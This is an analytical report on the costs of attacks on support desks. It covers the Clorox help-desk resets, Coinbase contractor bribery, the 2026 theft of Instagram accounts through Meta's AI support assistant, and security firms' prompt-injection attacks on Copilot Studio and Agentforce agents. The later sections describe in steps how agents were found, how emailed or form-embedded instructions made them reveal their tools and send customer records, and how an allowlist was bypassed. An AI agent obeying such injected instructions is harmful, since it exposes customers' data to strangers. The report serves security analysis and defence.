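An employee's login can be worth far more than a phone number. The household products maker Clorox had paid the IT services company Cognizant to run its employee help desk since 2013. In July 2025, it sued Cognizant over calls to that desk on 11 August 2023. The details come from Clorox's complaint, which includes transcripts of recorded calls, and no court has yet decided whether its account is right.

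The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes three calls to the help desk. In the first, a caller posing as a Clorox employee asked for a new password for Okta, a service that manages staff logins. The help-desk worker asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller did not have a password for that either, so the worker reset both. The caller then said the employee's Microsoft 2FA was not working, and the worker reset it. In a second call the same day, the caller had the Microsoft 2FA reset again. In a third, the caller got another Okta reset and had the desk change the phone number that received the employee's login codes.

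The intruder used this access to study the company's network and pick a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the intruder got that person's Okta and Microsoft 2FA reset and gained much broader access. The five calls led to eight resets or changes in total, and Clorox alleges that nobody verified the caller's identity for any of them.

Clorox's rules told help-desk workers to use a verification tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. The workers were also supposed to email the employee and the manager after a password reset. Clorox says they did none of this for the first employee. The emails may have mattered more than the questions, because an attacker who researches a company can probably find a manager's name, but an email to the real employee could have exposed the fraud while the attack was still under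 way.

Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that if the callers only had to ask, the failure was negligence rather than social engineering (Insurance Journal, 2025). She added that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts. The attacker's costs and gains are the same in either case.

Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider* reports that Clorox detected the intruders within three hours, but by then it had to shut down critical systems. It then halted production and processed orders by hand. Clorox claims $380 million in damages, including $49 million for repairs, with most of the rest from lost business. It has recovered $100 million from insurers.

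Those figures measure Clorox's loss, not the attackers' gain. SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* notes that nobody has confirmed the suspected link to Scattered Spider, and Clorox has not said whether ransomware was involved. The attackers may have earned a lot or nothing, but their phone costs were trivial. Even at the $1,000 per call that a criminal alliance offered recruits in 2026, five calls would have cost $5,000.

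Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's security "inept". Both companies could be partly right, because it is dangerous to have a help desk that doesn't verify callers or a network in which two stolen logins can lead to a shutdown of the whole business.

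According to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*, Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 but let most of the suit proceed. The law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* says the 2013 contract capped Cognizant's liability except for gross negligence. The judge declined to strike out the $380 million claim and treated password and 2FA resets as critical security functions rather than low-level administration.

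The ruling came before any trial of the facts, so it does not show that Clorox's allegations are true. But it does affect incentives, because a contractor that can leave a client with nearly all of its loss has little reason to spend money on slower, stricter calls.

The Clorox case is evidence of how much damage a few successful calls can do. It can't be used to estimate how often such calls succeed, because companies don't file lawsuits over calls their support desks refused.

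### Bribery at Coinbase's support contractors

Attackers can pay support staff instead of deceiving them. Coinbase (2025), the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, told regulators that someone had paid several support workers outside the United States to collect customer records. These included names, addresses, account balances, transaction histories and images of identity documents. The workers had no access to passwords or customers' funds, so the thieves used the records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them their cryptocurrency.

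*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes the bribes alleged in a lawsuit against TaskUs, a contractor that supplied some of the staff. The thieves allegedly paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. One worker in Indore, India, sometimes took 200 photographs a day and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. Coinbase says the theft affected more than 69,000 customers. TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data.

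*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that TaskUs paid its staff in India between $500 and $700 a month, so the bribe for a single photograph would have been about a third of a month's wages. Coinbase responded in part by opening a support centre in the United States, where higher wages would presumably make bribes more expensive.

The thieves' spending is harder to determine. Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K* reports an estimate from the same lawsuit that the bribes totaled at least $500,000. At $200 per photograph, that would buy only 2,500 photographs, while one photograph for each of the 69,000 customers would have cost $13.8 million. Perhaps some photographs showed many customers, or the bribes totaled far more than $500,000. The cost per customer was therefore between about $7 and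 $200.

Paying $200 for a customer's record can be worthwhile for a thief if the customer is rich. Waqas (2026), in *Bronx Man Arrested in $6 Million Fake Coinbase Support Scam*, reports that American prosecutors charged a man with stealing more than $6 million from over 50 Coinbase users by posing as support staff, or roughly $120,000 per victim. There is no public link between this man and the bribed workers, but if the customers in their records were worth as much to a thief, stealing from one in every 600 would have covered the price of the records. The thieves would also have had to pay to contact everybody.

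Coinbase refused to pay the thieves' $20 million ransom demand. It initially estimated that repairs and refunds would cost between $180 million and $400 million, and CryptoNewz's *India Arrests Former Coinbase Support Agent Over Data Breach* later reported that the cost had reached $307 million.

A bribed employee is much faster than a caller and doesn't have to be fooled. But if the thieves paid for each photograph, their costs rose with the number of photographs, so bribery was not a scalable attack.

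### What limited attacks on human desks

Prepaid plans accounted for about 77 million American connections in late 2019, and thieves left nearly all of them alone, even though the carriers' staff granted 78% of the SIM-swap requests in the experiment. Granting every request would have cut the cost of calls per successful swap by only 22%, and halving the length of each call would have saved the attacker more. Something other than a low success rate must have held attackers back at these carriers and at Cognizant, though other support desks may well have been stricter.

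Labour is the most likely limit on these attacks, at least where the typical account is worth little. Someone has to wait on hold, answer questions and, if the call works, empty the victim's accounts before the victim notices. Labour also limits thieves who already have the information they need. If a fake Coinbase employee could speak to ten customers a day, working through 69,000 customers would take 6,900 working days, or nearly 28 years. The few hours on the phone needed to attack a company the size of Clorox are hardly a limit.

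Callers to the support desks needed relatively little research on each target. The Princeton callers started with a name and a phone number, and Clorox's attacker allegedly needed little more than an employee's identity. Research mattered much more in the Coinbase fraud, because customers know their own balances and are more likely to believe a caller who knows them too. The thieves were willing to pay up to $200 for a photograph of that information, which suggests they had no cheaper way to get it.

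Language skill limits who can make the calls. A person familiar with the Coinbase fraud told Weiss and Roberts that the callers spoke unaccented North American English. One of the alleged hackers said that his team bribed the support workers, passed the data to others who specialised in talking to victims, and shared the proceeds with them. Their willingness to share suggests that not everyone could do the talking. Automated callers may also weaken this limit on calls to human support staff.

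Recording callers' voices seems to be a weak deterrent. Clorox has recordings of its attacker, but their main public use so far has been as evidence against Cognizant. Recordings can help police confirm a suspect's identity, but they can only help stop a call if someone compares the caller's voice with them during the call.

Arrest is a risk, though nobody can say how large it is per call. The British police arrested four people in July 2025 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports the arrest of a former support worker that December. Every insider, caller and partner is another person who may be caught and talk to the police. Yet some of the young hackers Weiss and Roberts describe wanted attention and excitement as well as money, and they competed over who could steal the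 most. Prison is likely to deter them less than it would deter a careful professional.

### Which limits an AI support agent removes

| Limit at a human desk | What happens at an AI support agent |
|---|---|
| Labour | Mostly disappears if a program conducts the attacker's side of the chat |
| Research on each target | Remains if software demands proof the attacker lacks, but may disappear if the model decides what counts as proof |
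| Language skill | Disappears in text chat, where accent and fluency no longer matter |
| Recorded voice | Disappears in text chat, though the company can keep a transcript and connection data |
| Risk of arrest | Falls because the attacker needs fewer accomplices, but remains wherever the attacker collects the money |

The loss of the labour limit matters most, and the research limit is the easiest for a company to preserve. An agent with a fixed check cannot forget to check a caller, as Tracfone's staff could. The same kind of software check could have protected the human desks too. Lee and colleagues recommended that carriers add technical safeguards because training alone would not be enough.

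An AI support agent also offers some protection, because thieves can't bribe it to photograph customer records as they bribed the workers in Indore. If software handles routine requests, the company can also stop giving thousands of low-paid staff access to those records. Thieves would then have to bribe someone in the smaller group of people who can change the agent's instructions or read its logs, or any human staff who still take the difficult cases. The company can also search every transcript for the same story told about different accounts, which is hard to spot when hundreds of employees each hear it once.

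Protection against bribery helps little if the agent will reveal the same records to anyone who tells it a convincing story. The thieves who targeted Coinbase allegedly paid $200 for a photograph and had to find an employee willing to risk prison. In the invented example of an AI agent with cheap restarts, a success costs $4 and nobody inside the company has to take a risk.

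## Instagram accounts stolen through Meta's support assistant, 2026

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support agent to send password resets to their own email addresses. Attacking this real agent was about as cheap as attacking the one in that example. Meta, which owns Instagram, later reported the thefts to several American states, so the case has official dates and an official count, which attacks on support desks seldom have.

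### Help for people who could not log in

Instagram had little human support for an AI agent to replace. Recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to the blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security. In December 2025, Meta was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook and had redesigned account recovery on both services, according to its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). The new process gave weight to the devices and places a user normally logged in from and offered an optional selfie video as further proof of identity.

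Meta launched its support assistant on 19 March 2026 everywhere its AI products were available (Meta, 2026). The assistant worked at any hour and typically replied in under five seconds. On Facebook it could reset passwords, change profile and privacy settings, and report scams. Meta said the assistant would take such actions on Instagram "in the future", but the company had already begun offering it to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

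The thefts came through this help with logging in, so one of the assistant's first jobs on Instagram was also one of its riskiest.

### How the flaw worked

Hackers posted videos of the method on Telegram, a messaging service. Krebs on Security describes the steps they showed, as does Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. The thief first used a VPN, a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home. The thief then started a password reset for the target's username, asked for more help and reached the assistant. When the thief asked it to use a new email address, the system sent a one-time code to that address. The thief gave the code to the assistant and could then set a new password.

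Meta explained the fault in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June. Meta used the name High Touch Support for the tool, not the assistant's public name. A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system was supposed to reject the request if the address the user gave differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it failed to compare the addresses properly and sent the link to an address that had never been associated with the account. Meta describes a reset link, while the videos showed a code, but both accounts involve the same failure to check the address.

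The code made the process look more secure than it was, since it went to an address the thief had supplied a moment earlier.

Location was another weak check. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that Meta appeared to treat a familiar location as evidence of ownership, which would explain why the thieves used a VPN. A VPN costs a few dollars a month, so to pass this check a thief only needed to know roughly where the target lived. MacRumors also reports that the system sometimes asked for a selfie and that thieves used AI to get past that step. Meta's letter mentions neither location nor selfies.

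Meta had other defences that might have caught the thefts. In its March announcement, it described an AI system that had stopped an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A VPN would hide the new location, and an honest customer who has just recovered an account is also likely to change the password and edit the profile.

### Six quiet weeks and a public weekend

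According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Hackers may have known about the flaw before then. The Decoder, citing the same Cybersecguru blog, reports that it was first mentioned on Telegram in late March, within two weeks of the launch. Perhaps people discussed the method before anyone used it much, or early thieves took so few accounts that Meta could not find them in its records.

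Many of the thieves wanted the shortest and most obvious usernames, such as single letters, first names and countries, which Instagram's earliest users took and collectors pay for. 404 Media's *Hackers Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to Instagram Accounts* describes long lists circulating on Telegram that paired each of these names with the city associated with the account. A message posted with one list warned that the method worked on only some of the accounts.

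The method became much more widely known on the weekend of 30 and 31 May, when pro-Iranian hackers released a video of it. Pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House, which had been dormant for years, and of the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the thefts, also lists the beauty retailer Sephora's account. Meta accepts that someone hacked the Obama account but disputes that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

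Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the thefts, and cancelled every reset link the faulty code had produced. It then required a security check on all potentially affected accounts before anyone could use them. On 1 June, its spokesman Andy Stone said Meta had fixed the problem.

The next day, more users reported losing their accounts. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reports that members of a Telegram channel said the method still worked and were advertising usernames for sale. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports a claim from another channel that Meta had only removed the button that opened the chat, and that hackers were now reaching the assistant through scripts. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, was among the people who reported stolen accounts.

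Meta's version is more believable, though it may not explain every report. The company told state attorneys general that it had taken the faulty code out of service, and a false statement to them would be serious. Sellers on Telegram, by contrast, profit if buyers believe their method works. Several hacking channels said the method had stopped working, according to a 404 Media passage reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Some users probably mistook Meta's own password resets and security questions for an attack, and a username on sale on Tuesday could have been stolen the week before. But The Decoder mentions reports of a second method, involving Facebook, that Meta had not yet blocked, and this may account for some of the later thefts.

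### What the count includes

The Maine filing lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. That total is closer to a maximum, although This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports it as "at least" 20,225. In the Nebraska letter, which covers 37 users in that state, Meta says it counted people who had a password reset through the tool, did not have 2FA and probably had an intruder in their account. It calls the result an upper bound because some of those people may have recovered their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the 20,225 total.

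The uncertainty follows from the flaw. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox and typed in a new address would leave much the same record as a thief. Meta's system could not distinguish between them during the chat, and the company's investigators may not have been able to afterwards.

Thieves took 20,225 accounts over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May, an average of about 460 a day. Meta has not published daily numbers, but they were probably very uneven because the method became much easier to copy in the last few days. If half of the thefts happened in the final two days, for example, the rate would have been about 240 a day before then and 5,000 a day at the end.

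The figure is a maximum only for the thefts Meta was counting. It leaves out accounts with 2FA, accounts taken by other methods, and any thefts before 17 April.

It is also unclear which countries the total covers. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats everyone in it as American, but the field on the Maine form is simply for the total number of persons affected. The two known state figures suggest that the total includes people outside the United States. Maine and Nebraska have about 3.4 million people, or 1% of the American population, and had 67 affected users. At that rate the whole country would have had about 6,700. Two small states are a poor sample, since owners of valuable usernames may be concentrated in places like California and New York. Still, for all 20,225 people to be American, the rate in the rest of the country would have to be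 about three times the rate in these two states.

### What 2FA stopped

Early reports disagreed about whether 2FA protected users. Quartz (2026) reported that the flaw let attackers bypass it. Krebs on Security reported that they could not, citing the hackers who released the video, who said their method had failed on every account with 2FA. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that hackers could request a password reset even when an account had 2FA.

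Meta's letter resolves most of the disagreement. The flaw let a thief reset an account's password, but the thief could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA. An owner with 2FA on would find that the old password no longer worked and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the thief had got in.

In one apparent exception, the app researcher Jane Manchun Wong told followers that someone had taken a secondary account with a four-letter username even though it had 2FA, according to Android Authority. The thief may have used a different method, or Wong may have been mistaken about the account's settings. Meta's total does not help determine which, because it includes only accounts without 2FA.

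If Meta is right, 2FA stopped every attempt on the accounts that had it, but it did much less to protect everyone else. Suppose a thief can take one in five of the accounts on a list, and then half the owners of those vulnerable accounts turn on 2FA. The thief now needs an average of ten attempts to steal an account instead of five. Doubling the attempts would matter a great deal if each one required a $500 phone call, but it matters little if each takes a few minutes of typing.

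### The notices and what followed

Meta notified the attorneys general of California, Maine and Vermont on 5 June, and also notified Nebraska's. It had already begun emailing some users about suspicious activity, and it planned to send the formal notices on 19 June, almost three weeks after it discovered the thefts. The Maine filing shows it did not offer identity theft protection. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at, but they could have read private messages and seen birth dates, phone numbers and linked accounts.

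Some victims had trouble getting their accounts back. MacRumors reports that the assistant could not restore the accounts and that victims had no way to reach a human employee. The delay helps thieves, who need to hold a stolen username long enough to sell it.

ClassActionU, a site that recruits people for group lawsuits, soon told affected users that they might be eligible to sue. No lawsuit or regulatory action over these thefts has been widely reported since. Facebook users whom hackers had locked out of their accounts were already suing Meta in a separate case. MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026) reports that Meta asked the court on 30 June to dismiss that case, arguing in part that its terms of service did not contain the guarantee that the users' contract claim relied on. If courts accept that argument, users will bear most of the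 losses from thefts like these, and Meta will have less financial reason to prevent them. Cognizant is in a weaker position than Meta because its client had a negotiated contract and $380 million in claimed losses.

Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other services. It does not seem to have announced a relaunch on Instagram. In September 2026, Meta still advertised help with regaining access to an account on its product page, *Customer support*, and still described the assistant's actions as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram". That wording closely matches the March announcement, so Meta may not have updated the page.

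### What an account cost and what it was worth

The official filings give the number of accounts and the length of the reuse window. Almost everything else in the model has to come from hackers' claims or guesswork.

| Part of the model | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt (c), by hand | $1.25 | Estimate: five minutes at $15 an hour |
| Cost per attempt (c), by a program | $0.05 | Guess |
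| Restart cost (r) | $0.05 | Estimate: a $5 VPN subscription spread over 100 targets, with a free email address and a shared list |
| Share of listed accounts that were vulnerable | 1 in 5 | Guess: hackers said only that some accounts worked |
| Cost per stolen account, by hand | $6.50 | Calculated from the estimates above |
| Cost per stolen account, by a program | $0.50 | Calculated from the estimates above |
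| Accounts taken (N) | Up to 20,225 | Meta's filing |
| Reuse window | 44 days, and perhaps over 60 | Meta's filing for the first figure, and press reports of Telegram messages for the second |
| Resale value | Over $500,000 for a group of short usernames | Hackers' claim, reported by Krebs on Security |

The calculation assumes that a thief tries each account only once. This is sensible if the result depends on the account rather than luck, because a second request will not remove an owner's 2FA. Each target then costs c + r, and with one in five accounts vulnerable, each stolen account costs five times that. If only one in twenty were vulnerable, a stolen account would cost $26 by hand or $2 with a program.

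The chance that an attempt is blocked hardly matters when another attempt costs so little. Meta may have blocked some of the thieves' connections, but a blocked thief could choose another VPN location and open another free mailbox.

Finding the method probably took very little effort too. It contained no clever wording, and an honest customer with a new email address could have discovered the flaw by accident.

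These thieves could tell from the username which accounts were worth attacking, whereas the attackers Herley describes have trouble picking out good targets. There are only 18,278 possible names of one to three letters and about 457,000 of four, and a program can list them all in a moment. Finding a target's city took more research, which is presumably why the shared lists included it. Once one person had looked it up, everyone in the channel could use it.

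The value of the stolen names is much less certain than the cost of taking them. IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* puts two of them, @hey and @jowo, at over $1 million together, which is hard to reconcile with a valuation of half a million dollars for a whole group. These figures are valuations, not completed sales, and people selling stolen names have reason to exaggerate. At the low end of the market, a buyer on Telegram who asked for lists of names with prices gave $10 as an example.

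If the $500,000 figure is right and all the other stolen accounts were worthless, the 20,225 accounts would still have been worth an average of about $25 each, nearly four times the estimated cost of taking one by hand. If only one in twenty listed accounts was vulnerable, the thieves would have roughly broken even by hand and made a large profit with a program. They could have done better by attacking only short names, and it is not clear why they took so many accounts if few were valuable. Some thieves may have wanted an account's followers or a trusted identity for scams.

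Making money from the stolen accounts was probably harder than stealing them. A stolen username is worth less to a buyer if Instagram may return it to its owner, and some buyers must have lost the usernames they had paid for when Meta imposed a security check after shutting down the tool. A thief who sold a name in April had more than a month to spend the money before that check. MacRumors quotes a security researcher who said that Telegram channels "made lots of $$$" from the flaw but gave no figure.

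TechCrunch notes that before the assistant, thieves who wanted these names had to trick the owner into revealing a password, take over the owner's phone number or bribe someone at a phone company. Each method took work on every target, so it made sense only for the most valuable names. At $6.50 per theft, a thief could profit from stealing a name that would sell for $20.

### What publicity did

The last weekend of May fits Herley's point that scalable attacks attract both rivals and defenders. The method worked for at least six weeks while it circulated among people who traded in usernames, but for only a day or two after hackers posted a video and defaced famous accounts. MacRumors reports that thefts increased when the method became public. Meta shut the tool down the same day that, according to Krebs on Security, word was spreading across several Telegram channels.

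The publicity probably prompted the repair, though Meta has not said how it discovered the flaw. The thefts had continued for 44 days without Meta noticing, even though some owners must have complained, and Meta noticed them on the same weekend they became public.

The attackers who ended the reuse window apparently had little interest in selling usernames. They posted political images on a government account, which brings in no money and is certain to alert the company. Florêncio and Herley leave such attackers out of their model because they do not seek profit, but in this case such attackers may have cut short the profits of everyone who did. A company can't rely on attackers like these to reveal a flaw. If only careful thieves had known about this one, it might have lasted until there were too many complaints to ignore.

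### Whether the assistant was at fault

Meta's defence is that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" while a bug in a separate code path failed to check the address. It also objected to press descriptions of the thefts as a data breach, The Decoder reports, on the ground that nobody had broken into its systems. (It nevertheless reported them to Maine under the state's data breach rules.)

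Critics blamed the decision to give a chatbot this power. 404 Media wrote that the thefts showed the "extreme risk" of handing support to AI. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a system that allowed one-step account takeovers. Computing reported that Gergely Orosz, who writes a software engineering newsletter, said Instagram's engineers had strong incentives to use AI and none to work on security. Android Authority mentioned unconfirmed reports that layoffs and transfers had shrunk Instagram's trust and safety division by 60%. None of this establishes how the bug got into the code, and Meta has not explained it.

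The promised repair supports Meta's explanation of where the fault lay. Meta said the software would compare the address with the account before any reset, and did not mention changing the model or its instructions. Meta seems to have intended a fixed-check agent and released one with a broken check.

But Meta's defence is too narrow, because the system still gave accounts to strangers even though one part of it worked properly. The model was the only part that dealt with the person making the request, and Meta apparently didn't make it responsible for noticing that the address was new. Willison's criticism therefore holds even if Meta is right about the bug. Because the chat had so much power over accounts, a single coding mistake was enough to lose one, and users without 2FA had no second safeguard.

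The thefts were social engineering by the definition used here, since the thieves got access by pretending to own the accounts, but they were an unusually weak form of it. At most carriers, the Princeton callers needed an excuse and an answer to at least one question, whereas the Instagram thieves needed only a username, a plausible location and, in some cases, a fake selfie. The thefts succeeded almost entirely because of an ordinary software flaw. The case is therefore good evidence of what can happen when attackers don't need to persuade a support agent, but not of how easy it is to persuade a language model.

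The Next Web is too generous to human agents when it argues that one would have verified the requester's identity first. Carriers' staff granted 78% of the requests in the SIM-swap experiment, and Cognizant's workers allegedly did not verify the caller in any of five calls.

### Would a web form have lost as many accounts?

If Meta had put the same faulty code behind an ordinary web page, with one box for the username and another for an email address, attacking it would have taken even less effort than attacking the assistant. A program can submit a form without holding a conversation, and at one request per second it could try every name of one to three letters in about five hours. Rate limits would slow it down, but Meta could apply them to a chat as well. Judging by effort alone, thieves should be able to steal at least as many accounts per day through a form with this bug.

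The rate of theft was low enough that people could have done the work by hand. At five attempts per success and five minutes per attempt, stealing 460 accounts a day would take about 192 hours of work, or 24 people on eight-hour shifts. A few busy Telegram channels could supply that many people. Most reports of scripts date from after the announced repair, so the thieves may never have used the full speed that an automated support desk allows. If they had, they might have stolen the same number of accounts in days.

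A password reset form would probably have been less likely to have the bug, or to keep it for six weeks. The usual form asks for a username and sends a link to the address on file. It has no field for a new address, and an engineer who saw one would ask what it was for. In a chat, a customer can type anything, so anyone who thinks of a request that the underlying code accepts can make it. Testers have to think of those requests first, without the list of fields that a form would give them to check.

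Ordinary forms can have similar flaws. In January 2024 the software company GitLab disclosed that, since May 2023, a bug in its password reset page had allowed reset emails to be sent to an unverified address. As at Instagram, 2FA prevented a thief from logging in with the new password. GitLab said it had found no abuse on the sites it ran itself. Exploiting the GitLab bug took a specially constructed web request, which few people would send by accident, while Instagram's took only a sentence in plain English. The easier method is likely to spread faster, but the company's own testers should also find it more easily.

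The assistant probably did not make each theft cheaper than a faulty form would have. It more likely made the flaw easier to create and to overlook. Compared with a human support desk, though, it made a large difference to the cost. At one success in five attempts, 460 thefts a day means about 2,300 fraudulent requests a day. If each took an employee ten minutes, Meta would have needed some 48 people working full time to handle them, and at least one might have noticed how many customers with very short usernames were reporting that they had lost their email.

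## Finding and questioning exposed business agents

The Instagram thieves knew where to find Meta's assistant, and each successful chat gave them one account. Other companies' agents are harder to find, and a stranger can't tell which ones can reach anything worth stealing. But an agent that looks up customer records may have access to all of them, so one successful conversation can yield far more than one account. In 2025 and early 2026, three security companies published attacks on business agents. Zenity attacked a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Noma attacked Salesforce's Agentforce, and AppOmni attacked ServiceNow's Virtual Agent. All three companies sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from making the attacks sound alarming.

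### Finding agents in bulk

Copilot Studio lets employees who can't program build an agent by writing instructions in plain English and choosing which company systems it can use. Each agent gets its own web address, and Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* explains why outsiders can guess many of these addresses. The address combines an identifier for the company, a short prefix and a version of the agent's name. Anyone can look up the identifier using the company's domain. Most builders keep the default form of the prefix, which leaves only three letters or digits to guess, and they often choose obvious names. Zenity's researchers wrote a program that tried likely combinations and found tens of thousands of agents.

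Three letters or digits allow 46,656 combinations, so a program trying fifty likely names with each combination would have to test about 2.3 million addresses to cover one company. At 100 requests per second, that would take six and a half hours if Microsoft did not slow the program down. The attacker pays for some computer time and doesn't need a password or an employee's help.

Another method is to search for links to agents, which requires no guessing. Companies often embed an agent in their own website, which creates a link from the site to the agent, and some commercial search engines specialise in indexing links. Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* reports that one search of this kind returned about 5,000 Copilot Studio addresses. If a month's subscription to the search engine costs $100, each address costs two cents.

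An attacker doesn't have to repeat Zenity's research either, because the free toolkit *power pwn* includes a program that finds Copilot Studio agents and tests whether strangers can use them. Anyone can run it, including companies checking their own agents. According to Zenity Labs, attackers already automate at least the first step, looking up companies' Microsoft identifiers. Zenity Labs says AADInternals, a free website for these lookups, began to require a login because attackers' programs were using it.

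The number of these agents that are vulnerable is much less certain. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* repeats Zenity's warning that over 3,500 public agents were wide open to attacks like Zenity's own. A summary in *Total Recon* of a talk by Zenity researchers Efrat and Ben Chaim (2026) puts the number of agents that required no login in the thousands, across several platforms. Neither figure shows how many agents disclosed anything valuable. Many agents are public so that customers can use them, and Zenity Labs accepts that finding one is not in itself evidence of a vulnerability.

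Suppose that one address in ten leads to an agent that anyone can use, and that one in a hundred of those agents can reach records worth selling. An attacker would then have to check 1,000 addresses, on average, to find one such agent, which would cost $20 at two cents per address. Talking once to each of the 100 open agents among them would add $5, at the five cents per conversation assumed earlier. Both shares are guesses, but if valuable agents were ten times rarer, the search would still cost only $250, half of what a criminal alliance offered for one phone call to a human help desk.

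Microsoft (2026) confirms the general pattern but gives no numbers. Its security team repeatedly finds agents in real companies that anyone can use without logging in, or that have more access than they need. In its example, someone on a support team connects a help-desk agent to an internal database and turns off the login because only colleagues are supposed to know about the agent. No one on the security team gets an alert.

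Microsoft has made it harder to expose a new agent by accident. Copilot Studio agents used to be public by default, according to Zenity Labs, but now they require a company login by default. Builders who turn off this requirement see a warning, which won't stop those who think their agent is harmless, but administrators can forbid the change.

### What an agent discloses about itself

Once attackers find an agent, they need to know what it can do. In October 2024, Microsoft published a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent read emails from clients, looked up their past dealings with the firm and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a two-part account from 2025, describes an attack on a simplified copy that Zenity built, not on McKinsey's own agent.

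The copy monitored an inbox that accepted mail from anyone. The researchers emailed it a prompt injection telling it to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, the files it consulted, and it did. A second email, with small changes, got the agent to list its tools. These included one that retrieved customer records from Salesforce, one that sent email, and an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses. The researchers then knew which file to ask for and which tools to use.

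Noma's first step in its attack on Agentforce was even less conspicuous. According to Noma's report, reproduced in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), the researchers started by asking the agent a simple question about mixing colours. The agent answered correctly, which showed that it would respond to requests unrelated to its job. Any customer might ask such a question out of curiosity, so a company could hardly block people for it.

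Much of the work in Zenity's demonstration was preparation. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, based on a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides the demonstration into fourteen steps and classifies four of them as discovery. Much of the work in Scattered Spider's early calls to help desks was also preparation, but a caller has to listen, take notes and sound plausible, whereas the agent in Zenity's demonstration sent back its own inventory in writing.

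### Customer records by email

The second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the data theft, which did not require any employee to open or approve anything. In a third email, the researchers asked for the contents of the file the agent had named, and the agent sent all of it, about ten rows. Zenity estimates that the method could extract about 100 rows at a time from a larger file. In a fourth email, the researchers told the agent to use its Salesforce tool and send them the results. The agent replied with dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one message.

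Zenity's article describes this as extracting the company's entire customer database. The demonstration falls somewhat short of that, since a large company would have far more records than fit in one email. CX Today reports that the agent was connected to a Salesforce sandbox, a test system, so no real company lost data. Still, nothing in the account suggests that the agent would have refused a request for the next batch of records.

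On 21 February 2025, Zenity told Microsoft about the attack. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000 for the finding, which it rated critical. Zenity's tests suggest the fix was mainly a filter that recognises malicious text before the agent reads it. The original emails stopped working, but Zenity warned that other wordings could still get through. Tenable, another security company, showed in December 2025 that a simple prompt injection could still make a Copilot Studio agent disclose several customers' records.

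### A web form and a five-dollar domain

Noma's ForcedLeak attack began with a form that anyone could fill in. Companies use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature to put forms on their websites or at trade fairs, and whatever a visitor enters goes into the company's customer database as a sales lead. Most fields hold 40 or 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000, enough for a long set of hidden instructions.

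The instructions do nothing until an employee asks Agentforce to deal with the lead. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how the agent then followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions. It looked up other leads' email addresses and put them into an image's URL. Loading the image sent them to a server the attacker had chosen.

Salesforce defended against this last step with a list of trusted domains from which its pages could load images. Noma noticed that the registration of one listed domain had lapsed, bought the domain for $5, and set up a rented server to receive the data. The Hacker News (2025) gives the same price. The $5 covers only the domain, not the researchers' time, which must have been worth far more.

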